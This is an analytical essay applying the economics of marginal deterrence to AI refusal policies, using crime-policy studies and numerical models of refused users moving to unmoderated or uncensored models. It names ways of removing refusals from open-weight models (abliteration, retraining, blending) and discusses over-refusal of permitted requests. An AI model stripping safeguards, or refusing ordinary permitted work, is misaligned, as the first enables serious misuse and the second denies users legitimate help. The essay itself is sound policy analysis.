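# Marginal deterrence and the costs of uniform refusal in AI safety policies

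## What marginal deterrence is and how it came to be applied to AI refusals

Marginal deterrence is the effect that graded penalties have on which harmful act a person commits, given that they will commit one. The English proverb "one might as well be hanged for a sheep as for a lamb" expresses the reasoning. According to World Wide Words, sheep stealing was once a capital crime in England, and the penalty was the same for a lamb as for a full-grown sheep. A thief who had already decided to risk hanging had no reason to stop at the lamb, since the full-grown animal was worth more. The naturalist John Ray printed a version of the proverb in 1678. A newspaper cutting in Bodleian Libraries' *Executions in Oxford* (2016) lists 44 men hanged in Oxford between 1778 and 1888 for crimes ranging from murder to sheep-stealing.

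The same reasoning may apply to AI systems that refuse requests. Suppose a chatbot refuses requests for a lewd story and for a weapon recipe in the same way. A user who gives up on it and sets up a model with no rules now has access to both, and can ask for the recipe as easily as the story.

### Origins in the theory of punishment

Montesquieu gave an early version of the argument in 1748. He wrote that robbers in China never murdered, because only those who also committed murder were cut to pieces. He also wrote that robbers in Russia always murdered, because the two crimes carried the same punishment and the dead could not testify. These were second-hand reports about distant countries and prove little, but they illustrate how the incentive works, because under the Russian rule a robber could kill a witness without increasing his punishment.

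The Milanese jurist Beccaria generalized this in *Of Crimes and Punishments*. If two crimes do unequal harm but carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from committing the greater one when it brings them more advantage. Equal punishment removes a reason to avoid the greater crime without creating a desire to commit it, so it matters only for people who stand to gain from going further.

Jeremy Bentham described the idea behind marginal deterrence in 1789, in his chapter *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences*. He argued that a legislator should first try to prevent all offences. Modern writers would call this absolute deterrence, the effect of a penalty on whether a person commits any harmful act at all. If a man is going to offend anyway, the legislator should want him to choose a less harmful offence that would still suit his purpose. For example, if the law punishes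 ten blows no more than five, an attacker who has struck five "will be sure to give you five more." Bentham also cautioned that a scale with finer distinctions than people can perceive is worse than useless, because they cannot respond to those distinctions. Designers of refusal policies might keep this caution in mind.

*Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey by Polinsky and Shavell (1998), reports that economists then mostly neglected the subject until Gary Becker's 1968 article. Becker treated the offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100. Since catching people is expensive and raising the penalty is cheap, this raises the question of why every penalty should not be set at the maximum.

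The Chicago economist George Stigler made marginal deterrence a term of economics in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974), which first appeared in 1970. He rejected Becker's solution of counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society, because he doubted that any society values what a murderer gains from murder. He argued instead that punishment must be limited because of how offenders choose between crimes. If the state executes people for both minor assault and murder, there is no marginal deterrence to murder, and if a thief loses his hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. On a rational scale, Stigler held, the expected penalty rises with the offender's expected gain, so that a bigger crime never leaves the offender better off than a smaller one.

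Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a polluter whose waste does $100 of damage per gallon. If the expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, the polluter has the right incentive at each gallon. They also describe a recurring difficulty in the subject. To make penalties rise steeply enough, a legislator may have to set those for lesser acts so low that they no longer deter some people from offending at all, so marginal deterrence can weaken absolute deterrence. Friedman and Sjostrom (1993), in *Hanged for a Sheep*, asked whether the more serious crime should always carry the heavier punishment, and economists since Stigler have found that the answer depends on conditions.

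### Refusals, and the models that do or do not refuse

In a refusal, a model or a filter around it declines some or all of a request on safety grounds. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that developers either train the model to decline or run separate automated filters that stop text before the user sees it. Dai and colleagues asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, which is not negligible for encyclopedia text.

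Some of those refusals were probably over-refusals, where a system declines a request that its provider's own policy would allow. Others followed the provider's policy, such as DeepSeek's frequent refusals on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Over-refusals are mistakes by the provider's own standard, and providers already want to fix them. The argument from marginal deterrence also applies to mildly harmful requests that the provider does mean to refuse.

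A uniform refusal policy answers mild and severe requests with the same refusal. A graded policy becomes stricter as the possible harm rises. Between a full answer and none, it may use partial compliance, which gives general information but omits details that would enable harm, or verified access, which gives vetted users answers that the provider withholds from the public.

What a user can do after a refusal depends on where else models run. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can read or block any request and ban the account that sent it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for lay readers, gives Meta's Llama, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that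 people who run such a model on their own machines can switch off any safety tool that sits outside it. The developer also cannot recall the weights after release. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was getting over three million downloads a month.

A model can be both open-weight and hosted, because "open-weight" describes what the developer has published and "hosted" describes where the model is running. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights and also serves the models from its own machines, where it can see what users ask.

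An unmoderated model is one that runs where no provider monitors or blocks requests, whereas an uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. Developers of the major open-weight families typically train them to refuse before release, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the trade in altered versions. A person who downloads Llama and runs it unchanged therefore has an unmoderated model that still refuses many requests. To uncensor it, someone has to suppress the internal signals that produce refusals (a technique called abliteration), retrain the model to comply, or blend it with a model already altered in one of these ways. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026.

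Uncensored models can also be subject to oversight. Venice.ai, a commercial service, sells access to them through its own interface, and a company in that position could monitor and block requests if it chose to. Oversight and refusals can therefore end separately. A user who moves from a hosted model to a downloaded one escapes oversight at once, but the refusals remain unless the user also finds or makes an altered version.

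Marginal deterrence is also easily confused with marginal risk, a term from the debate about whether developers should release open models. Marginal risk is the risk that an open model adds beyond what people could already do with substitutes such as hosted models or a search engine. Marginal deterrence instead compares a lesser act with a worse one that the same person might commit. The two are connected in practice, because if an open model adds little to what a search engine offers, driving users towards it does little damage, however clumsy the refusals.

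### The complaint about uniform refusal

People objected to uniform refusal long before anyone connected it to the economics of crime. When GPT-3 and the first public image generators were new, critics on the AI safety community's forums were already complaining that companies used the word "safety" for filters against nudity and swearing. Later critics there added that a chatbot would give the same justification for refusing to write a racy story as for refusing to explain how to make a plague. They worried mainly that people who saw a love scene blocked for "safety" would stop listening when somebody used the word about a pandemic.

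The charge was almost literally true of some models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, gathered 144 bare refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that 72% of them were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary their wording and give reasons. An explanation may persuade some users to drop the matter, but better wording does not make a policy graded, because a user who gets a polite explanation and no answer has much the same options as one who got the stock sentence.

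The most vocal critics are people who run their own models. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit community for running models at home. Members called the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic" and compared a model limited for safety to a dull knife. The uses they defended were mostly mild, such as horror fiction and erotic role-play. They also thought restrictions were futile against bad actors, who will exist whatever models are available, and warned that removing open models from trusted sites would create a black market with less secure channels. That warning is about displacement, where activity blocked in one place moves elsewhere, but it concerns bans on open models rather than refusals by hosted ones. Less committed users also complain that chatbots turn down innocuous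 requests, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports.

Some members of the AI safety community, however, defended broad filters from the start. They pointed to a bot built on GPT-3 that strangers had talked into making violent threats, and noted that office firewalls block pornography and games alongside real security threats with little controversy. One commenter argued that because so many people want erotica, they constantly attack the filters against it, and developers learn how weak their guardrails are before they are needed to stop anything worse.

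Providers have relaxed their refusals somewhat. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it would give more weight to "intellectual freedom", and Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. Providers thus accept that refusals have drawbacks, but not necessarily that refusing mild requests makes severe misuse more likely. Bodies concerned with misuse of open models tend to propose changing those models instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for open-weight models that resist tampering, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research toward the same goal. If that research succeeded, users refused by a hosted model would have worse alternatives, and the case for relaxing hosted models' refusals would weaken.

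By 2026 the argument had reached computer security, where it is harder to dismiss. A defender who investigates a break-in has to handle the same malicious code as the attacker, so a filter that judges only the text will stop both. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) mathematically models an attack from this stage of the dispute, the one by AI agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Unlike in the quarrel over racy stories, the people asking for looser refusals here are professionals whose job is to protect systems, and the information they want is dangerous in the wrong hands.

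### From penalties to refusals

No published paper appears to argue against uniform refusal under the name of marginal deterrence. The closest is *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which applies ideas from Becker and Stigler to the AI itself. One model solves problems, a second audits the answers, and training penalises the solver when the auditor catches it out. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* examines what would deter AI agents from attacking. Neither considers how to deter a user whom a model has refused. Critics and defenders of the argument about refusals have so far applied Stigler's theory informally, and it fits imperfectly.

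A refusal differs from a punishment in that it comes before the harm and deprives the user only of an answer. More important, English law applied to a sheep thief anywhere in the country, while a provider's rules apply only on its own service. A refused user always has an outside option, the best alternative still available. Starting to use it involves a switching cost, which is the one-time money, time and skill needed to set it up. Once a user has set up the alternative to get a mild request answered, making severe requests there adds no further switching cost. The switching cost therefore corresponds to hanging in the proverb, which was the penalty for stealing either a lamb or a sheep.

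This counts against a refusal policy only if refused users leave for unmoderated models and more severe misuse happens there than would have happened otherwise.

A user who is refused can leave, but can also rephrase the request, do without, or keep using the same service for everything else. In the r/LocalLLaMA discussions, some people name filters among their reasons for running models at home, but Lee and colleagues also found members who wanted privacy, reliability and cheap experimentation. Because the forum is made up of people who have already switched, it cannot show what share of refused users switch.

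Users who leave after a refusal may only move to another company's hosted model, which is usually the easiest alternative and where a provider can still monitor them. Lee and colleagues report that people are put off open models mainly by a steep learning curve and weaker general performance. If one refused user in ten left, and one in ten of those ended up on an unmoderated model, the policy would have moved one refused user in a hundred to such a model. That could still be serious if that user were unusually determined to do harm.

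The claim about severe misuse is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what people would have done if providers had responded differently. The Singapore Consensus describes open-weight models as "empirically common for some forms of misuse". That fits the claim, but it would also be true if people intent on severe harm went straight to open models without trying a hosted one. In that case, a gentler answer to mild requests would not have changed what they did. The claim holds only if some people arrived for something mild and went on to something worse, or if a provider would have noticed and stopped some people had an earlier refusal not sent them to models it could not monitor.

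## When graded penalties reduce harm and when they do not

Economists model the choice between crimes as a comparison of net gains. An act with gain *b*, probability of punishment *p* and penalty *s* is worth *b* − *ps*, the gain minus Becker's expected penalty. People choose the act worth most, or none if every act is worth less than zero. Penalties achieve absolute deterrence when they make every act worth less than zero, and marginal deterrence when they change which act is worth most.

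### A worked example

Suppose either act has a 0.5 chance of being detected, and a determined offender would gain 5 from a mild act and 8 from a severe one. If both carry a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 5 for each. The mild act is then worth 0 and the severe act 3, so the offender commits the severe one. If the legislator cuts the penalty for the mild act to 2, the expected penalty for that act falls to 1. The mild act is now worth 4 and the severe act still 3, so the offender commits the mild one.

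The cut also affects a casual offender, who would gain 3 from the mild act and has no interest in doing anything worse. At a penalty of 10, the mild act is worth −2 to this person, who does not commit it. Lowering the penalty to 2 raises the act's value to 2, so the casual offender commits it.

Suppose the mild act does 2 units of harm and the severe act does 20. Lowering the penalty for the mild act then prevents 18 units of harm for each determined offender and adds 2 for each casual one. Grading therefore reduces total harm if there are fewer than nine casual offenders for each determined one. At nine it makes no difference, and above nine the uniform penalty leads to less harm.

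| Penalty for the mild act (severe act stays at 10) | Determined offender | Casual offender | Harm from one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | severe act (worth 3, against 0) | nothing | 20 |
| 5 | severe act (worth 3, against 2.5) | mild act (worth 0.5) | 22 |
| 2 | mild act (worth 4, against 3) | mild act (worth 2) | 4 |

The middle row shows the most harmful outcome. The determined offender switches to the mild act only when its penalty falls below 4, but the casual offender starts offending as soon as it falls below 6. If a legislator cuts the penalty to 5, the casual offender commits the mild act and the determined offender still commits the severe one. A policy with slightly graded penalties can therefore do more harm than one with no grading.

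A legislator who could raise the severe penalty above 16 would not face this trade-off. Offenders would then lose by committing the severe act, and the mild penalty could stay at 10. The conflict between marginal and absolute deterrence arises because penalties have a ceiling. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the ceiling on fines is the offender's wealth. If a refusal counts as a penalty at all, a chatbot provider's ceiling is low, because the provider can do little more than refuse and close the account.

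The nine-to-one threshold also depends on counting only harm. If we also count offenders' gains, as Becker did, the casual offender's act brings a gain of 3 for a harm of 2, and grading is worthwhile no matter how many casual offenders there are. Stigler's objection to counting such gains is weaker for mild requests to a chatbot than for murder, since a novelist who gets a violent scene written gets a benefit that most people would count.

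### Grading by penalty or by detection

The example assumes that the police detect mild and severe acts at the same rate. Suppose instead that they can choose a rate for each, and detect the severe act with probability 0.9 and the mild act with probability 0.55. Both penalties stay at 10. The determined offender now expects to lose 9 from the severe act, which gains him 8, and 5.5 from the mild act, which gains him 5, so he commits neither. The casual offender also commits neither. Because the penalties are equal, the difference in expected penalty comes entirely from detection.

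The economist Steven Shavell generalized this result in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992). He concluded that the best penalties for different acts are equal when the authorities can set enforcement separately for each act. As Becker's argument suggested, a larger fine with fewer inspectors can deter just as well, so a legislator who wants to save money keeps raising fines and cutting detection until every fine reaches the maximum.

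This stops working when one enforcement effort covers many offences. A police officer at the roadside sees drivers who litter as well as drivers who speed through red lights, and the state cannot reduce patrols for litterers alone. It needs enough officers on the road to deter the most dangerous driving, and their presence makes a modest fine enough to deter littering. Penalties should therefore rise with harm even if each driver is tempted by only one offence. Shavell added that they may need to rise more steeply when people choose among offences, because marginal deterrence then matters as well.

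So penalties can be graded by their probability instead of their size, and to some extent they already are. Polinsky and Shavell note that the police can discourage kidnappers from killing by putting more effort into catching the ones who do. According to FBI figures, American police cleared 66% of murders and 26% of reported robberies in 1997. If both crimes had carried the same sentence, the expected sentence for murder would still have been about two and a half times as long. A provider with a separate filter for biology can do something similar by watching that subject more closely than others.

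Detection does not necessarily rise with harm, though, because some severe acts are expensive to detect. Louis Wilde, a Caltech economist who worked on this problem at the same time as Shavell, starts *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence* (1992) from the extreme version of Becker's argument, in which the penalty is so large that nobody offends and the state never has to carry it out. In the working-paper version, Wilde (1989) reports that his model implies larger penalties for more harmful acts only in some special cases, and he leaves readers to decide whether those cases are reasonable. Comparisons across different crimes also require what he calls jointness in enforcement costs, meaning that the cost of policing one crime is linked to the cost of policing another.

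Friedman and Sjostrom weaken the intuition further. They find some reason to presume that the possibility of a worse crime should lower the penalty for the lesser one, but the effect can also go the other way. For example, a harsher penalty for kidnapping gives kidnappers more reason to kill a witness, but it also reduces the number of kidnappings, so fewer victims are at risk of being killed. They add that even if the expected penalty should rise with severity, the sentence itself need not, because the worse offender may be easier to catch.

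Whether graded penalties help also depends on when offenders make their decisions. Shavell and Wilde both assume that an offender chooses a single act at the start. In *Marginal Deterrence When Offenders Act Sequentially*, Friehe and Miceli (2014) instead let the offender commit a first crime, see how much evidence it left, and then decide whether to commit a second to avoid punishment. They find that the first crime should often carry less than the maximum penalty, even when the police can set detection separately for each crime. In their numerical example, the maximum fine is 10 and the best fine for the first crime is about 6. Offenders go on to the second crime at most 2.3% of the time, but that small risk justifies the much lower fine. When Friehe and Miceli cut the harm of the second crime from 0.8 to 0.1, the best fine for the first rises to the maximum, the same as for the second.

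Friehe and Miceli's result applies only partly to AI refusals. Like their kidnapper, a user who leaves a hosted model because it refused to write an erotic story, and later asks the new model for a weapon recipe, acts in sequence. But the kidnapper kills because the penalty for kidnapping gives him a motive, and being refused a story doesn't give anyone a motive to want a weapon.

### Why some very minor acts should be legal

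People who cause harm can usually choose how much. A polluter can release any amount of waste, and a thief can take any sum. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, model people who choose how severe an act to commit and who differ in how much they gain from a more severe one. In their model, the authorities monitor every act at the same rate but can punish each differently. Because monitoring costs money and penalties have a ceiling, the authorities cannot simply charge everyone for the harm they do.

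Mookherjee and Png conclude that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm does. In the earlier example of the polluter whose waste does $100 of damage per gallon, each of the first few gallons should add less than $100 to the expected penalty. They also conclude that a range of very minor acts should carry no penalty. For more harmful acts, the extra penalty may be larger or smaller than the extra harm, depending on how expensive monitoring is compared with prosecution and punishment.

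The case for legalising minor acts is that punishing them can weaken the deterrent against worse ones. To keep someone to a minor act, the authorities must make every worse act less attractive, which requires a difference in penalties. Because penalties have a maximum, any penalty for the minor act leaves less room for that difference.

Adding a third act to the worked example shows the effect. Suppose the determined offender would gain 3.5 from a trivial act that does 0.1 units of harm. The legislator leaves this act unpunished and keeps the penalty for the other two at 10. The trivial act is then worth 3.5 to the determined offender, the mild act 0 and the severe act 3, so the offender commits the trivial one. The casual offender still has no reason to commit the mild act. But if the legislator penalizes the trivial act by more than 1, the determined offender goes back to the severe one.

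Legalising the trivial act prevents 19.9 units of harm for each determined offender who switches to it and adds 0.1 for each extra person who takes it up. Total harm therefore falls as long as fewer than 199 extra people take up the act for each offender who switches. When the penalty for the mild act was cut instead, the limit was nine. The advantage disappears if the trivial act is a poor substitute for the severe one. If the determined offender gained only 2.5 from the trivial act, they would still prefer the severe act, and legalising the trivial one would achieve nothing.

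### What three-strikes laws did

In theory, grading penalties can reduce harm, but whether it does depends on how many people switch between acts and how many a penalty deters altogether. The best-known evidence comes from American "three strikes" laws. Between 1993 and 1995, 24 states passed or strengthened laws that imposed very long sentences on repeat offenders. Most required a life sentence, with no release for at least 25 years, on a third conviction for a serious violent crime. The average sentence for people who entered prison for murder in 1992 was 23.5 years. A robber with two strikes could therefore expect about the same punishment whether or not he killed the witness.

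In *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, Marvell and Moody (2001) compared homicide rates in all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, allowing for age structure, the economy, prison population, and fixed differences between states and years. They found that after a state passed a three-strikes law, its homicides were 10–12% higher than they would otherwise have been, which would be about 1,400 extra deaths a year across the 24 states with such laws. Very few offenders would have to change their behaviour to produce this increase. There are about six murders for every thousand other violent crimes, so one additional killing per thousand would raise the murder count by about 17%.

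Marvell and Moody also estimate a long-run increase of 23–29%. They calculated it from the short-run effect and from how strongly each year's homicide rate follows those of the previous two years, rather than observing it directly. Their data end in 1998, at most five years after any of the laws took effect.

The short-run result holds up under several checks. Other crimes hardly changed, so a general crime wave in those states is an unlikely explanation. Homicide had already been growing slightly faster in those states before the laws, but the gap widened sharply once the laws took effect. Part of the estimated increase comes from New York, which had no such law and where homicides fell by 62% between 1993 and 1998. Without New York, the estimate drops to 7–8%.

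A more serious problem is that the estimated effect was smallest in the states with the harshest laws. California applied its law to any third felony and had sentenced 4,468 people under it by July 1998, far more than any other state. Its estimated change in homicide was close to zero. Georgia had the next most severe law and the next smallest effect. Most other states hardly used their laws, yet many of them had large estimated increases in homicide. Marvell and Moody suggest that in the harshest states deterrence and longer imprisonment offset the additional murders. But they found almost no sign that the laws reduced other crimes on average across all the states. Relying on the 10–12% figure therefore requires explaining why offenders reacted most to laws that prosecutors seldom applied.

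Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis, in *"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, found the same association with homicide in 188 large cities between 1980 and 2000. Their data were finer but covered the same laws and largely the same years, so anything else different about those states in the 1990s could have biased both studies.

Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, studied California's three-strikes law by using the order of people's offences rather than comparing states. Only certain offences, such as burglary, could count as a first strike, but after that any felony counted. Someone who committed a burglary and then a theft therefore had two strikes and faced a third, while someone who committed the theft first had only one. Iyengar compared people with the same offences in different orders, before and after the law, using offenders arrested in Los Angeles,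 San Francisco and San Diego in the 1990s.

The law seems to have had both of the effects that the theory predicts. People facing a third strike were 28% less likely to commit another crime within two years of release, and those facing a second strike were about a fifth less likely. But when people facing a third strike did offend, the crime was about 9 percentage points more likely to be violent. Robbery rose as a share of their crimes and burglary fell. Robbery involves force, but it has much the same purpose as burglary and carried the same minimum sentence on a third strike. Murder did not rise, which fits Marvell and Moody's finding of almost no effect on homicide in California. Iyengar points out that premeditated murder could still bring the death penalty, so offenders still had a reason not to kill.

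Iyengar could not fully separate two explanations for the larger violent share. Some burglars may have become robbers, as marginal deterrence predicts. Or the law may have deterred burglars more than robbers, leaving a more violent group without making anyone more violent. She found some evidence of switching, such as an increase in rapes charged together with burglary or theft. The same ambiguity would affect any finding that dangerous requests make up a larger share of what people ask unmoderated models.

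Iyengar estimated that the law reduced violent crime overall. Each year, people committed about 74,000 fewer violent crimes and 148,000 fewer non-violent ones because some stopped offending, while the shift in severity added 21,000 violent crimes. California resembled the worked example with many casual offenders, where high uniform penalties deter more harm than they provoke. However, the law both raised penalties and made them more uniform, and Iyengar did not estimate whether a scale that was just as harsh for violent crime but milder for theft would have done better or worse.

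Some of California's gain came from crime moving to other states. Among people who reoffended, those facing a third strike became 8.5 percentage points more likely to do so outside California, most often in Nevada or Arizona. Iyengar estimates the total at 50,000 displaced crimes, and she thinks her method misses some of the people who left. This displacement is closer to the complaint about AI refusals than the murders are, because these offenders were leaving for a place with milder rules. A refused user can do so more easily, by opening another program rather than moving to another state.

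Researchers disagree about how much the law deterred anyone. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared people convicted of a strikeable offence with people tried for one but convicted of a lesser offence. They also found a significant deterrent effect, though Iyengar says it was concentrated among violent offenders, which counts against the idea that the law mainly deterred thieves. She objects to their method because the law made defendants less willing to accept plea bargains, so the people convicted before and after it may not be comparable. A review of deterrence research published by the funder Coefficient Giving covers California's law, and its author concluded that most of the better studies found tougher sentences deterred "not much". If so, milder penalties for lesser crimes would tempt few new offenders. But people who take little notice of sentence length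 may not respond to differences between sentences either.

### Kidnappers and legislators

Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2013), in *A Note on Marginal Deterrence*, studied kidnappings in Sardinia from 1960 to 2012. When Italy increased the penalty for kidnapping, bringing it closer to the penalty for murder, a larger share of kidnappings ended in death. When it later increased the penalties for murder, the share fell. The study is small, but it has one advantage over the American work: the law changed in both directions, and a steady trend in violence could not easily explain both results. However, it covers only one crime on one island, and a kidnapper has an unusually strong reason to compare the two penalties, since the victim may be able to identify him.

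Legislators appear to grade penalties much as the theory recommends, though this is little evidence of how offenders respond. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019), in *Marginal deterrence at work*, tested Mookherjee and Png's model on inmates of American prisons who had committed their crimes between 1953 and 2003. The average sentence for first-degree murder was 30 times the sentence for attempted trespass. The model implies that a higher maximum penalty allows longer sentences for lesser crimes, and sentences for the same type of crime were at least 19% longer in states with the death penalty, or about 2.4 years for the average inmate. It also implies longer sentences where policing is cheaper, and sentences were about 8% longer where police wages were one standard deviation lower.

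These are correlations, and states with the death penalty may have harsher judges. Crinò and colleagues respond that the difference is larger for more severe crimes, whereas general harshness would lengthen all sentences alike. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because harsh judges may be especially harsh on serious crimes.

An earlier version, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), also reported that inmates in states with steeper penalties had committed less severe crimes. That would be direct evidence that grading works, but the abstract of the published article omits it. The sample of 7,963 inmates also excluded anyone serving a life sentence or awaiting execution, because such sentences have no length in years. States with steep penalties may give life sentences to more of their worst offenders. Excluding those offenders would make the remaining inmates look less dangerous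 even if the penalties had deterred no one.

### Whether offenders know the penalties

All of this depends on people knowing roughly what penalty each act carries. Marvell and Moody doubted that offenders knew much about three-strikes laws, at least at first. The only evidence they found was about publicity, including a study that found extensive coverage of California's law in Los Angeles. They argued that offenders could respond without knowing the law accurately, because a robber who wrongly believes he faces life in prison has the same motive to kill a witness as one who does face it. This could explain why homicides rose in states that rarely used their laws, but not why they rose least in California, where the law was publicized and the risk of a life sentence was real.

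Iyengar takes the opposite view, citing sociological research in which offenders understood the sentencing rules and their own position under them. Her method depends on detailed knowledge of this kind, since two people with the same convictions will behave differently only if they know, or a lawyer has told them, that a burglary followed by a theft counts for more than a theft followed by a burglary. Her results suggest that some did know, unless people who commit the more serious crime first changed in some other way after 1994.

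A graded scale that would otherwise reduce harm can also increase it if only some offenders know about it. In the worked example, suppose that the legislator cuts the mild penalty to 2 and only the casual offenders hear about it. They begin to commit the mild act, while the determined offender still believes that both acts carry a penalty of 10 and commits the severe one. The change adds mild offences without preventing the severe one. Chatbot users can learn how it responds more easily than a burglar can learn about sentencing, because they only have to ask it. But someone who gave up after a refusal last year has no reason to know that the provider has since relaxed its policy.

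## Modelling what a refused user does next

In each of the models above, the authorities punish the offender by taking money, liberty or life. When a chatbot declines to write an erotic story, the user is no worse off than if the chatbot did not exist. Stigler's argument is about how to grade penalties, so it seems not to apply to a refusal, which imposes none.

The objection is right that refusal is not punishment. It is closer to what writers on military strategy call deterrence by denial, which works by convincing an adversary that an attempt will probably fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives the example of a parked car. Cameras and anti-theft devices reduce a thief's expected gain and make the thief more likely to turn to an easier target. But going elsewhere takes effort, and with refusals that effort can take the place of the penalty.

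### Replacing the penalty with a switching cost

Suppose a user can set up an unmoderated model that answers every request, at a one-time switching cost *F*. Its answers are worth a fraction *q* of what the hosted model's would be. Let *m* be the total value to the user of good answers to their mild requests, and *s* the total value of good answers to their severe ones.

Under uniform refusal, the hosted model provides neither mild nor severe answers, so the user switches if *q*(*m* + *s*) is greater than *F*. If the hosted model answers mild requests, the user already has *m* and switching adds only the severe answers, so the user switches only if *qs* is greater than *F*.

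When *F* lies between *qs* and *q*(*m* + *s*), the user switches only because the provider refused the mild requests. After switching, the user can make severe requests at no further cost, and does so if *s* is above zero.

Stigler's offender chooses between a lesser crime and a greater one. Here, the user wants both mild and severe answers, and getting around the refusals once gives access to both. The value of the mild answers therefore helps justify the effort. Answering mild requests removes that reason to make the effort, but it does not make anyone want severe answers less.

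*Crime and punishment* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) analyses a similar problem among cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices. In the model, a cartel chooses how much to overcharge and how much to spend on hiding, for example by using unregistered phones or meeting abroad. If the authorities raise the fine by the same amount for every level of overcharge, the cartel spends more on hiding. It is then less likely to be caught, so a larger overcharge becomes more profitable and the cartel raises its prices. If the fine instead rises more steeply with the overcharge, the cartel lowers its prices.

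Setting up a private model is like spending on concealment, because one setup makes every later request safer for the user. But the result for cartels depends on a leniency programme, which lets a member inform on the others in return for a smaller fine. A higher fine makes informing more tempting, so the cartel has to hide better to keep its members loyal. A chatbot user acting alone has no accomplices, so the cartel model supports the general idea but doesn't prove it for refusals.

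### An example with 1,000 users

In this example, 1,000 users all value their mild requests at 60, and *q* is 0.8. Of these, 900 have no interest in a severe answer, 90 casual users value one at 10, and 10 determined users value one at 100. A "severe act" is a severe request that gets an answer, whatever the user does with that answer.

Suppose the switching cost is 40, so users move to an unmoderated model only if switching is worth more than that to them. Under uniform refusal, switching is worth 48 to users with only mild needs, 56 to casual users and 128 to determined ones. All 1,000 switch, and the 100 with some interest in a severe answer get one. If the hosted model answers mild requests, those values fall to 0, 8 and 80, and only the 10 determined users switch. Uniform refusal therefore adds 90 severe acts and prevents no mild ones, because everyone gets the mild answers from an unmoderated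 model.

At a switching cost of 60, only the determined users switch under either policy, and each policy leads to 10 severe acts. Uniform refusal now stops the other 990 users from getting mild answers. If those answers do any net harm, uniform refusal is the better policy.

The full range of switching costs gives a less tidy picture than these two cases suggest.

| Switching cost | Uniform refusal | Mild requests answered | Policy with less harm |
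|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 100 severe, 1,000 mild | 100 severe, 1,000 mild | No difference |
| 8 to 48 | 100 severe, 1,000 mild | 10 severe, 1,000 mild | Answering mild requests |
| 48 to 56 | 100 severe, 100 mild | 10 severe, 1,000 mild | Answering, if a severe act does over 10 times the harm of a mild one |
| 56 to 80 | 10 severe, 10 mild | 10 severe, 1,000 mild | Uniform refusal |
| 80 to 128 | 10 severe, 10 mild | 0 severe, 1,000 mild | Answering, if a severe act does over 99 times the harm of a mild one |
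| Above 128 | None | 0 severe, 1,000 mild | Uniform refusal |

The ranking changes several times as switching becomes harder. When the difficulty is below 8, even casual users will switch for the severe answer alone, so the provider's treatment of mild requests makes no difference. Between 80 and 128, even determined users will no longer switch for the severe answer alone, but they will switch for the mild and severe answers together.

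Lower quality can deter switching just as a higher switching cost does. If *q* fell from 0.8 to 0.5 while the switching cost stayed at 40, only the determined users would switch under either policy, as they do at a cost of 60. Real switching costs and quality differ between tasks and have changed quickly, so a refusal policy that is harmless one year could become harmful the next.

In this example, uniform refusal never produces fewer severe acts than answering mild requests. This follows from the set-up, because a user who is refused both kinds of answer always gains at least as much by switching as one who is refused only the severe kind. The conclusion could change if mild answers helped people commit severe acts, for example if someone could assemble a dangerous procedure from the answers to a series of harmless-looking questions.

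A provider may be able to keep the casual users without answering every mild request. At a switching cost of 40, they stay as long as it refuses no more than two-thirds of their mild requests by value. At that limit, the refused requests are worth 40, and 0.8 × (40 + 10) equals the switching cost. This policy leads to only 10 severe acts and still blocks two-thirds of the mild answers for the other 990 users, so on these numbers it does less harm than either refusing or answering all mild requests. But if the true switching cost is 35, the same policy drives away all 90 casual users, and severe acts go back up to 100. A provider that knows the switching cost only roughly would be wise to refuse much less than the threshold allows.

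### Who wants severe answers, and what they can get

All 90 extra severe acts come from people who would take a severe answer if it were free but would not pay 40 for one. If these people had no interest in severe answers, both policies would lead to 10 severe acts. The figure of 90 in 1,000 is illustrative, and the true number could be far lower. Most people who want horror fiction presumably have no use for a weapon recipe. But some might become curious once they have a model that answers anything, and the refusal would then have helped create both the demand for severe answers and the access to them.

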